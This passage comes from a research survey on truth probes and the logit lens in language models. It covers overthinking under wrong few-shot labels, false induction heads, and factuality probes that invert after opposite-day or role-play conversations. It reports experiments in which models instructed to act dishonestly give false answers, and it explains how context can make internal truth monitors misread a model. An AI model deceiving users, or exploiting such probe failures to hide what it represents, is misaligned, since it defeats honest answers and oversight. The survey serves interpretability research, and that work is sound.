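$$(w_{\text{TRUE}} - w_{\text{FALSE}})^{\top}\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where $w_{\text{TRUE}}$ and $w_{\text{FALSE}}$ are the rows for the two label words. This has the same form as a linear probe. But the direction comes from the model's own output matrix instead of labelled examples, so it needs no training and is the same at every layer and for every prompt.

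Halawi and colleagues argue that high accuracy means more for the logit lens than for a probe. Hidden states have so many entries that a probe can often separate two classes even along a direction that plays no part in the model's answer. The lens reads only along a direction that the model uses for its output. Low accuracy means less for the lens than for a probe, however, because a layer may contain the right answer in a form that the lens can't read.

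### Where the answers diverge

Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the first layer where the gap between accuracy under correct and permuted labels reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it fell between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It was layer 9 for Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 for Llama-2-7B.

After the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. With permuted labels, an answer decoded from an earlier layer could therefore be better than the final one. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. The table shows average calibrated accuracy in percent, first for the full model and then for decoding at an earlier layer.

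| Model | Earlier layer | Permuted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0 → 44.6 | 54.2 → 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4 → 47.7 | 65.5 → 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2 → 46.1 | 61.7 → 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Llama-2-7B, which isn't in the table, did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets.

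An earlier layer can show this kind of gain without containing the right answer. In a two-class task, random predictions would score 50%, which is higher than the score of a final layer that follows swapped labels. Given the number of classes in each of the 14 datasets, random predictions would average about 37%. GPT-J's 47.7% at layer 16 is well above that, so the layer did contain information about the items. But the same layer scored 64.0% under correct labels, so the wrong labels had already lowered its accuracy by 16 points.

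### The choice of label words

Halawi and colleagues repeated the analysis on SST-2, a set of film reviews, with 15 prompt formats. Under wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of the formats, all of which used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as label words. The four formats without this pattern used Yes and No, True and False, or star ratings of 0 and 5. The last format, with "liked" and "hated", did badly even with correct demonstrations.

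When "A" and "B" replaced "Positive" and "Negative", accuracy still fell in the later layers, but the earlier layers never did better than chance. Halawi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than learning new names for the classes, because if that were all, meaningless labels would have produced results like those of permuted ones.

The early answers may simply reflect the wording of the input, rather than a judgement that the final layers then discard. A glowing review is full of praise, so its hidden state may point towards the word "good" before the model has done much with the question. The word "true" has no such connection to the content of a review. If this explanation is right, early decoding should work less well with True and False, the most common labels in truth datasets. The pattern isn't strict, though, as Llama-2-7B gained from early decoding on the paraphrase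 and inference tasks that used those labels.

### Heads that copy the wrong label

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Halawi and colleagues switched off only the heads after layer 16 in GPT-J, accuracy under permuted labels rose to 47.6%, almost the same as when they removed those layers entirely. Switching off the feed-forward parts of those layers instead gave 38.0%, so the late heads were responsible for most of the overthinking.

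To find individual heads, they looked for ones that attend to the labels of similar demonstrations. For the leek, such a head would attend to the labels after "carrot" and "onion". If $A_{\text{same}}$ is a head's total attention to labels in the item's own class, $A_{\text{other}}$ its attention to all other labels, and $K$ the number of classes, its score is

$$\text{PM} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{K-1}.$$

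A head with 0.6 of its attention on the first group and 0.2 on the second would score $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$ in this three-class task. One that attended equally to all three classes would score 0.

Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of five GPT-J attention heads to zero. These heads, which they call false induction heads, had the highest scores on the toy dataset. On the other 14 datasets, zeroing them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9%, and accuracy under correct labels fell by 1.3 points. The gap shrank by 31.5% with random labels and by 15.1% with half-correct labels. Removing five randomly chosen heads barely helped with permuted labels.

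This is good causal evidence because the heads were identified on one task and affected many others, but more than half of the gap remains unexplained. Halawi and colleagues may have missed other components that copy labels, or setting the heads' outputs to zero may have disrupted the model in ways that lowered accuracy.

### What correct demonstrations do to the layers

Demonstrations also rearrange hidden states when all their labels are correct. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave six Llama and Mistral models 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with zero to five demonstrations. They also fine-tuned each model to answer without demonstrations. At every layer, they clustered the hidden states at the last token and compared the clusters with the subjects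 and with the four answer letters. The table gives the best match, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Subject, five demonstrations | Letter, five demonstrations | Letter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |

The subject clusters appeared in early layers and the letter clusters in late ones, with a sharp change around the middle of the network. Adding demonstrations strengthened the subject clusters and moved their peak to earlier layers, while fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers. Yet Llama-3-8B was almost as accurate after fine-tuning (64.8%) as with five demonstrations (65.1%). Two set-ups with similar accuracy can therefore give a probe quite different hidden states.

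Part of the subject result may come from the demonstrations themselves. They were drawn from a set with only five examples per subject, so every five-demonstration prompt on a subject contains the same five examples in some order. The hidden states for these prompts could be similar because most of their text is the same.

Principal component analysis or k-means, applied to early-layer activations from a few-shot dataset, could easily find these subject clusters instead of truth. A probe trained with truth labels is less likely to pick up subject instead of truth because, as Doimo and colleagues note, a straight boundary can separate answers that do not form distinct clusters.

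### Wrong demonstrations in newer models

Several later studies repeat some but not all of Halawi and colleagues' analysis. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by an item that described a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11 but never at layer 14. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell, but only to 49%.

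This closely resembles overthinking, but the scoring differs in an important way. Liu measured accuracy only on the dog items, so a middle layer that yielded "dog" for every item would also score 100%. The experiment clearly shows that late layers change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the middle layers had identified the correct one.

The results for attention heads also differ. In Pythia-1B, switching off the two heads that most promoted the repeated label did not reduce the effect, but replacing the outputs of four heads with those from a run with better demonstrations recovered 88% of the lost probability. Liu takes this to mean that other heads can compensate for missing ones, so removing a few heads may not be a reliable way to make a model ignore wrong labels.

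Liu also found that the last few demonstrations can have a disproportionately large effect. Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dog items correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. One correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last, but had no effect if it came first. Reporting only the number of wrong labels therefore omits their position, which may decide the result.

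*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) applies trained probes and the logit lens to Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In one of its two tasks, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed the wrong operation. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across the two tasks. The probes detected both the right and the wrong operation from the early-to-middle layers on, while the logit lens showed almost no confidence in either until the late layers.

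This shows that a probe can find information long before the lens does, although the comparison is not exact because Jiao and colleagues reworded the prompt for the lens. We can learn little from it about factual truth, because the model could not know the operation without the demonstrations, so there was no fact for the wrong example to contradict.

Newer models also differ in how far they follow swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5% to 79.3%. Swapped labels lowered its accuracy, but the model never used the label words with their meanings reversed. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned to give the swapped answer on some tasks. A truth probe's training set could therefore contain mostly factual answers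 or mostly answers that copy the swapped labels, depending on the model and the task.

### A decoded answer and a truth direction

In probing, whether a decoded answer follows the facts or the examples therefore depends on both the layer and the demonstrations' labels. At layer 10 of GPT-J, a researcher would get much the same answers with correct and permuted labels, but at layer 25 the answers would often differ. Comparing two sets of demonstrations at a single layer could miss or exaggerate the effect of the labels.

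None of this establishes what happens to a separate truth direction. A model that consistently answers "sport" for vegetables still has to recognise vegetables, so following permuted labels requires the very information that the answer seems to contradict. Suppose the hidden state for a true or false statement is

$$h_\ell = y\,(a_\ell\,w + b_\ell\,t),$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, $w$ is the direction that the logit lens reads, and $t$ is perpendicular to it. If swapped labels change $a_\ell$ from 1 to −1 in late layers, the lens goes from an AUROC of 1 to an AUROC of 0. A frozen probe along $t$ would still have an AUROC of 1, provided that $b_\ell$ stayed positive. A refitted probe could also succeed by using $w$ with its sign reversed.

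Halawi and colleagues measured only the equivalent of $a_\ell$. Their results would be the same whether swapped labels left $b_\ell$ unchanged, reversed it or reduced it to zero. Only a trained probe can distinguish these cases, and at least one factuality probe reverses after a few wrong answers in the prompt.

Other probes appear unaffected by incorrect demonstrations. Bao and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and applied them to question-answer pairs that followed several demonstrations. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy generally rose when the prompts included demonstrations, and on MMLU it was nearly the same whether all the demonstrations were correct or some were wrong. The probes seemed to classify the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context.

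The choice of layer could also explain this result. Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of this model. In Llama-2-7B, an older model with the same number of layers, the answers diverged between layers 13 and 17, so the probes may have read the hidden states before wrong labels had much effect. The demonstrations were also only partly wrong, and in GPT-J such demonstrations had less than half the effect of consistently permuted labels.

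Evidence from another kind of context suggests that later layers might behave differently. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed the vector between true and false responses to a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle ones, around layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. In three of the four models, they became less similar again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The study used passages rather than demonstrations. Its prompts also told the model which response to give, so the vectors may partly represent that instruction.

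A direct test would be to train a probe at every layer on items that follow correctly labelled demonstrations, freeze it, and apply it to the same items after four, eight and 40 demonstrations with swapped labels. Refitting the probe at each layer would help to explain any fall in the frozen probe's AUROC.

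## A few reversed answers that invert a factuality probe

Partly wrong demonstrations had almost no effect on the truth probes that Bao and colleagues tested, but a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, was much less stable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe clearly separated right answers from wrong ones when nothing came before the question. After an instruction to answer in reverse and two reversed answers, the probe scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones.

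That prompt is close to a few-shot prompt with two wrong demonstrations. The other experiments put longer conversations or stories before the question, so they are evidence about context in general more than about few-shot format.

### Yes/no questions and the margin score

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions for the dataset and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right, which balanced the Yes and No answers. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the model's identity. Other questions concern the topic of a particular conversation.

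Each question becomes a contrast pair. The probe takes the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No", so it can score answers the model would not have given. The probe is a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions, with the other 10% held out.

If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before conversion to a probability, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

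where $a_i^+$ is the right answer and $a_i^-$ the wrong one. The table gives made-up scores for two questions.

| Question | Context | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Empty | 3 (No) | −2 (Yes) | 5 |
| Is the Sun larger than the Earth? | Empty | 2 (Yes) | −1 (No) | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Reversed answers | −1 (No) | 2 (Yes) | −3 |
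| Is the Sun larger than the Earth? | Reversed answers | 1 (Yes) | 0 (No) | 1 |

The margin falls from 8 to −2, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean that the ranking has flipped for every question. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.25.

A context that raised every score by the same amount would not change the margin. Raising only the scores for "Yes" would not change it either, because "Yes" is the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other. A simple preference for one word therefore does not easily explain a negative margin on a balanced set.

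### Opposite day

The opposite-day prompt has three turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. In the first, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In each of the other two, the user asks a question. The replies are that the Fortune 500 are not US companies but are located in Antarctica, and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

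The margin on held-out science questions fell substantially after the first turn and became negative after the reversed answers. A second probe, trained to separate ethical answers from unethical ones, also reversed. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% in an empty context to 11.8% after the full prompt. Qwen3 14B showed a noisier version of the same reversal and was less accurate to begin with.

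The separation weakened after the instruction and inverted after the examples, but the examples always followed the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what two reversed answers would do alone. The first reply, which the researchers wrote themselves, makes the two effects harder to distinguish. Its statement that today is not opposite day and that the model will not answer in reverse could be a refusal or agreement already expressed in reverse. The two examples may have mattered mainly because they settled which it was. Separating the effects would require at least a prompt with only the reversed examples and one with a clear instruction followed by unrelated turns.

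An instruction can reverse a model's answers without any examples. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to act as a dishonest assistant and judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% under a neutral prompt to 10%. The effect varied greatly between models. Accuracy fell from 98% to 60% for the 70B version of Llama 3.1, and only from 96% to 92% for Mistral-7B.

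Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer each prompt asked for, and these worked under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They take this as a sign that the factual signal persists when the model is told to lie. That is plausible, but under the deceptive prompt the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. They also refitted the probe for each prompt, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on one prompt and then frozen would have inverted under another.

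### Training on both kinds of prompt

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first probe had tracked the answer the model treated as appropriate, which normally matches the facts because developers train models to answer factually. They therefore trained a new probe on generic questions, asked both in an empty context and after the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the answers by the facts in both cases. A probe that tracked only the appropriate answer would be wrong on about half of this training set.

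The new probe gave a direction for factuality that still worked on opposite day, and the researchers then tested it on two conversations. One, from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written the replies in either conversation, but the researchers inserted them as if it had.

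The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions throughout both conversations but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's own answers, shown here in percent, followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
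| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the better test of factuality because the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The dataset counts the model's denials of having experiences as factual.

The original probe, trained without opposite-day prompts, gave similar results on both conversations. Mixed training therefore corrected the reversal in the training set but did little for reversals outside it. A researcher who tested the new probe only on opposite-day prompts would probably have thought the problem was solved.

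Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by its accuracy on generic questions after the conversations, so the probe's stability on them is a little less impressive than it looks. But topic questions had lower margins than generic ones in nearly every layer where a probe could reliably read factuality, from about layer 24 onwards, so the main pattern doesn't depend on that choice.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did worse. Of 100 runs, 70 classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a conversation, many of those 70 scored below chance even on generic questions.

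The effect also seems to depend on model size. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at processing long contexts, so these results are only weak evidence that the problem grows with scale.

### Replayed conversations, arguments and stories

The researchers also tested whether Gemma's hidden states would change as much in a conversation of its own as they did with replayed text. They repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies made it necessary. The margin on consciousness questions flipped in much the same way. Evidently, reading false claims as its own earlier replies is enough to change a model's hidden states, even if the model did not generate them.

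The change can also reverse quickly. In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma reads it taking each side in turn. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma switched sides. In a separate test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on chakras questions moved much of the way back but stayed negative.

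Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. In these prompts, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the reply contains one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test changed it somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that hidden states adapt more when the text gives the model a role to play. But the stories and conversations also differ in other ways. Each story is told in a single reply and makes claims about a fictional world, while the conversations span many turns in which the model makes claims about itself. A closer comparison would use the same false claims and the same number of turns in both.

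All these probes read the answer after it has appeared, so they can't show whether the factuality direction affects which answer the model gives. A separate experiment changed hidden states just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same change made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as in an empty context. The effect of a steering direction can therefore reverse too, though not in every conversation where the factuality probe reverses.

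### Why earlier statements might affect a truth direction

Even a model trained only to predict text can benefit from tracking whether the text so far is reliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that has encoded the first claim as false can better predict the second.

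Their direct evidence from natural text is limited. In a corpus of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if labels were independent. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would count as a false event, so the clustering is weak evidence about unreliable writers.

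The toy model makes the argument precise. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The first pair therefore indicates whether the second is likely to be correct.

If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible attributes, a model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of

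$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

A model that knows whether the sequence is reliable should give it a probability of 1 in a reliable sequence and $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ in an unreliable one. With many attributes, knowing this lowers the average prediction loss by approximately

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The gain is one bit when half the sequences are reliable, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the 99% case, with 512 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair has a loss of about 15.6 bits on a wrong second attribute, while a model that recognises the sequence as unreliable has a loss of 9 bits. The average gain is still small because only 1% of sequences are unreliable.

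This may be why the signal appeared late in training. With these settings, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could not separate reliable sequences from unreliable ones until about batch 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong. The signal took longer to appear when more of the sequences were reliable.

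In the simplest version of the model, the separation comes from cancellation. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject, and the attribute in the text is added with the opposite sign. The two cancel if they match; otherwise both remain and make the hidden state longer. The next step rescales every vector to the same length.

Suppose every hidden state has a component of length 1 along a shared direction, and a wrong pair adds a perpendicular component of length $\sqrt{3}$. The vector then has length 1 for a correct pair and 2 for a wrong pair. After rescaling to length 1, the shared component is 1 for the correct pair and 0.5 for the wrong pair, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The probe could not do this before rescaling, because the perpendicular component points in a different direction for each fact. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more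 confident after a correct pair.

### Four statements in true or false contexts

Full-sized language models are also sensitive to false context. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama-3-8B gave the statement's correct ending a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true sentences.

To see whether this develops during training as it does in the toy model, they used Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from many stages of training. They joined four factual statements, with those before the last serving as a context that was either all true or all false, and took three measurements at the last statement. Memorisation is the share of statements the model completed correctly. The entropy gap is how much less certain the model was of the next token after a false context than after a true one. The third measurement is how well a probe could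 identify whether the context was true or false.

| Training step | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

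The model learned to encode whether its context was true and became less certain after false statements. Small differences in the probe's score mean little, because the score was 0.383 before any training and fell by about 0.05 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. The two phases also overlapped much more than in the toy model, with the probe and the entropy gap improving while the model was still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling creates the signal in Pythia, so the toy mechanism remains a possible but unestablished explanation of truth directions in large models.

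The Pythia probe classifies the context, while Lampinen and colleagues' probe classifies the latest answer. A signal for reliable context would not by itself invert the scores for answers. After two false answers, a third false one would make the text look even less reliable and a true one would make it look more reliable, so true answers should still score higher, though perhaps by less.

The probe could invert if the model also uses the context to predict the next answer. In the toy model, there are hundreds of possible wrong attributes, so an unreliable context spreads its prediction over many of them. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that predicts a false answer can predict the exact word. If its hidden state at the answer token records whether the answer matches that prediction, a wrong answer after reversed answers will resemble a right answer in an ordinary context.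 Neither group of researchers tested this directly.

A single reliability signal for the whole context also doesn't explain the conversations well, since many false claims about chakras left the probe's margin on basic science roughly unchanged. If co-occurrence explains the flips, the model must track reliability separately for different topics, or at least for different kinds of question.

### Belief, expected answers and roles

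An inverted probe could mean that the model has changed what it represents as true. It could also mean that the probe tracks the answer expected in context, or that the model is playing a role.

Context should sometimes change a belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama-2 and OLMo models descriptions of a picture, each followed by a claim about it. For example, a description of four children playing in water makes it more likely that they are wet. Truth probes generally responded to such premises. The researchers also moved a premise's hidden state along a truth direction, and the results suggested that this affected how the model assessed the later claim. But the probes often responded to irrelevant premises too, so a changed score does not show that the model has drawn a sensible inference.

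A change of belief is an unlikely explanation for the opposite-day result, because the prompt offers no evidence about sound in a vacuum, and reversing answers requires having the right ones, as does following permuted labels. A change of belief is more plausible for the chakras conversation, which contains many claims about chakras. Schouten and colleagues distinguish a model that takes a statement as true because the text asserts it from one that relies on its own estimate of whether the statement is true. The chakras result would require something like the first. In the argument about consciousness, however, the rapid reversals make a lasting change of belief unlikely.

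The opposite-day result fits the expected-answer explanation best. The model's answers and the probe reversed together, and training on both kinds of prompt corrected the probe. The later flips don't rule this explanation out, because that training covered only one way of changing the expected answer. It is harder to explain why the margin on generic questions also shrank when the model criticised its replies about chakras, since the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. The probe's score can therefore change without a matching change in the answers, perhaps because the model became less confident.

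Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, mainly because of the argument between two models and the weak effect of stories. Their evidence does not rule out the expected-answer explanation, since a role largely determines which answers to expect. The two explanations predict different results for a character who knows the truth but lies. The probe would still score true answers higher if it tracked the character's beliefs, but would score the lies higher if it tracked expected answers.

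Role-play sometimes changes a truth probe's scores only slightly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of historical figures through system prompts, fine-tuning or up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They compared falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light, with ones the figure would have rejected. Every method raised the first group's probe scores relative to the second's, but the two groups' absolute scores stayed close.

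The model's behaviour was consistent with this. Sturgeon and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned to play Darwin withdrew its claim about the ether when challenged, while staying in character. Across 15 roles, such models defended only 14.2% of the falsehoods their characters would have believed. On a probe scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, role-play fine-tuning raised the scores of the period beliefs by 0.05. Training that made a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

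Sturgeon and colleagues probed the last token of a statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply. Who makes the statement is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they moved the statement to the model's reply. The contexts differed too. Sturgeon and colleagues' biographical examples evoked a person, while the opposite-day prompt and the chakras conversation also showed the model giving the kind of false answers that the probe was then used to classify.

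## A bare statement or a question about it

The conversations that inverted the probe on Gemma 3 contained false claims or an instruction to answer in reverse, but a truth direction can also change when nothing in the prompt is misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements inside a question. For simple facts, the two kinds of probe pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Two other groups put information before a statement, one using passages and the other short premises. None of the three studies used demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

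### Two templates and nine tasks

The baseline template is the statement alone:

```
The city of Paris is in France.
```

The main alternative asks about it:

```
Is the following correct?
The city of Paris is in France. Answer:
```

In other prompts, Poulis and colleagues asked the model to answer TRUE or FALSE, or asked whether it was "able to evaluate" the statement according to its truthfulness. They also adapted the second question for arithmetic. They used nine sets of statements, each with equal numbers of true and false statements.

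| Group | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Simple facts | One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Simple facts | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. (shortened) |
| Counting | Two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting | Five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
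| Counting | Six cities, two countries | Of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. (shortened) |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

The study used two Llama 3 and two Gemma 2 models, all instruction-tuned, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At every layer, Poulis and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token and subtracted the training average. They then trained a logistic probe without an offset on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

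With bare statements, probes for simple facts and for counting two cities were almost perfect from the early to middle layers on. Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and longer lists. Even at its best, the probe for five cities had an AUROC of about 0.8, much lower than the probes for simple facts. The drop began with lists of three cities, probably because a model can handle a list of two by checking each city without counting.

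A probe could be highly accurate on one task without having found a direction that represents truth. The one-fact probe was nearly perfect on unnegated facts from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated facts almost exactly backwards. It became reliable on both in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw the same reversal in LLaMA-2-13B. Comparing templates in early layers may therefore mean comparing two directions that don't represent truth.

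### How far the directions agreed

Poulis and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two templates' directions for each task and layer. The similarity was low for every task in the early and middle layers, and close to zero for simple facts. It rose in the last layers for counting and arithmetic.

By contrast, the directions from any two of the questions were very similar despite the different wording. Unstable probes should have produced dissimilar directions across the questions too, so instability alone is unlikely to explain the low similarity with bare statements.

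The agreement is odd when the question is whether the model can evaluate a statement, because the literal answer doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so we can't tell whether the model treated this as a question about truth or whether the probes detected something that was present regardless of the question.

They then applied the bare-statement probes to the questioned statements. Results varied by task:

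- For arithmetic, the AUROC fell but did not collapse. The largest drop was for single operations at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even on bare statements.
- For single facts, negated or not, it fell sharply at some layers but not at others.
- For all three counting tasks, it was consistently much lower.

The prompt format was the same for every item in each test, so neither a constant shift in the hidden states nor a correlation between format and truth could have lowered the AUROC. The remaining explanations are a changed truth direction and a weaker truth signal. In some tasks, asking a question meant that probes could read truth only at later layers, and the delay was large for counting two cities. Before those layers, the bare-statement probe may have failed because the hidden states after the word "Answer" held little truth signal for any probe to find.

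### From arithmetic to facts

A second test kept the template fixed and changed the task. With bare statements, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations separated true from false simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. When the arithmetic and the facts were both put inside questions, the AUROC was 1.0.

That increase is small because the first figure was already high. Probes trained on two operations are more informative because they transferred weakly to simple facts without a question but reached 0.96 with a question. The question about evaluating arithmetic helped less than the other three questions.

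Poulis and colleagues conclude that asking for an assessment may partly align truth directions across tasks. The model's upcoming answer could also produce this alignment. After "Answer:", the right response is "Yes" for both a correct sum and a correct statement about Paris. Marks and Tegmark found that the hidden state at the end of a prompt can already encode the next word. A probe that tracked an upcoming "Yes" would therefore transfer from sums to cities even if the model represented their truth differently.

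The close agreement between the Yes/No and TRUE/FALSE questions shows that the direction is not tied to one particular word. It could still represent a positive answer ("Yes" or "TRUE") rather than truth. Asking "Is the following wrong?" would distinguish these possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No". The study has no template of this kind.

Adding the question did not improve every result. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed low under every template, and a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on bare statements about five cities. Even when trained and tested on sums with three operations, the probe using the "Is the following correct?" template reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The gains also differed in the Gemma models, where the question mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

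### Full stops, extra words and the word "Answer"

The two main templates end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon. To check whether that caused the change in direction, Poulis and colleagues tested this version of the question:

```
Is the following correct?
The city of Paris is in France. Answer.
```

The directions stayed close to those from the version with a colon, especially in the later layers, and their similarity to the bare-statement directions hardly changed. This rules out the punctuation mark as the main cause.

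They also removed the word "Answer", so the prompt ended with the statement. The directions then agreed closely with those from bare statements, even though the question still came before the statement. The directions changed only when the researchers read the hidden state after "Answer".

Two more controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with text of the same length. One began with "Green table running bright." and the other with "Read the following sentence." The table combines these results.

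| Text before the statement | Where the prompt ends | Similarity to the bare-statement direction | Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Statement's full stop | High | Not reported |
| Nonsense or "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low at most layers | About the same as for bare statements |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Lower still | Better |

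Extra words and an answer cue therefore account for some of the change in direction, but not for the better transfer, which also required a question about truth. The controls don't show how much of the change comes from the cue alone. Measuring that would require a prompt that adds only "Answer:" after the statement.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar contrast between the full stop and the final colon in a few-shot prompt, so the difference between the two templates may have as much to do with the reading position as with the question.

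### Supporting and conflicting passages

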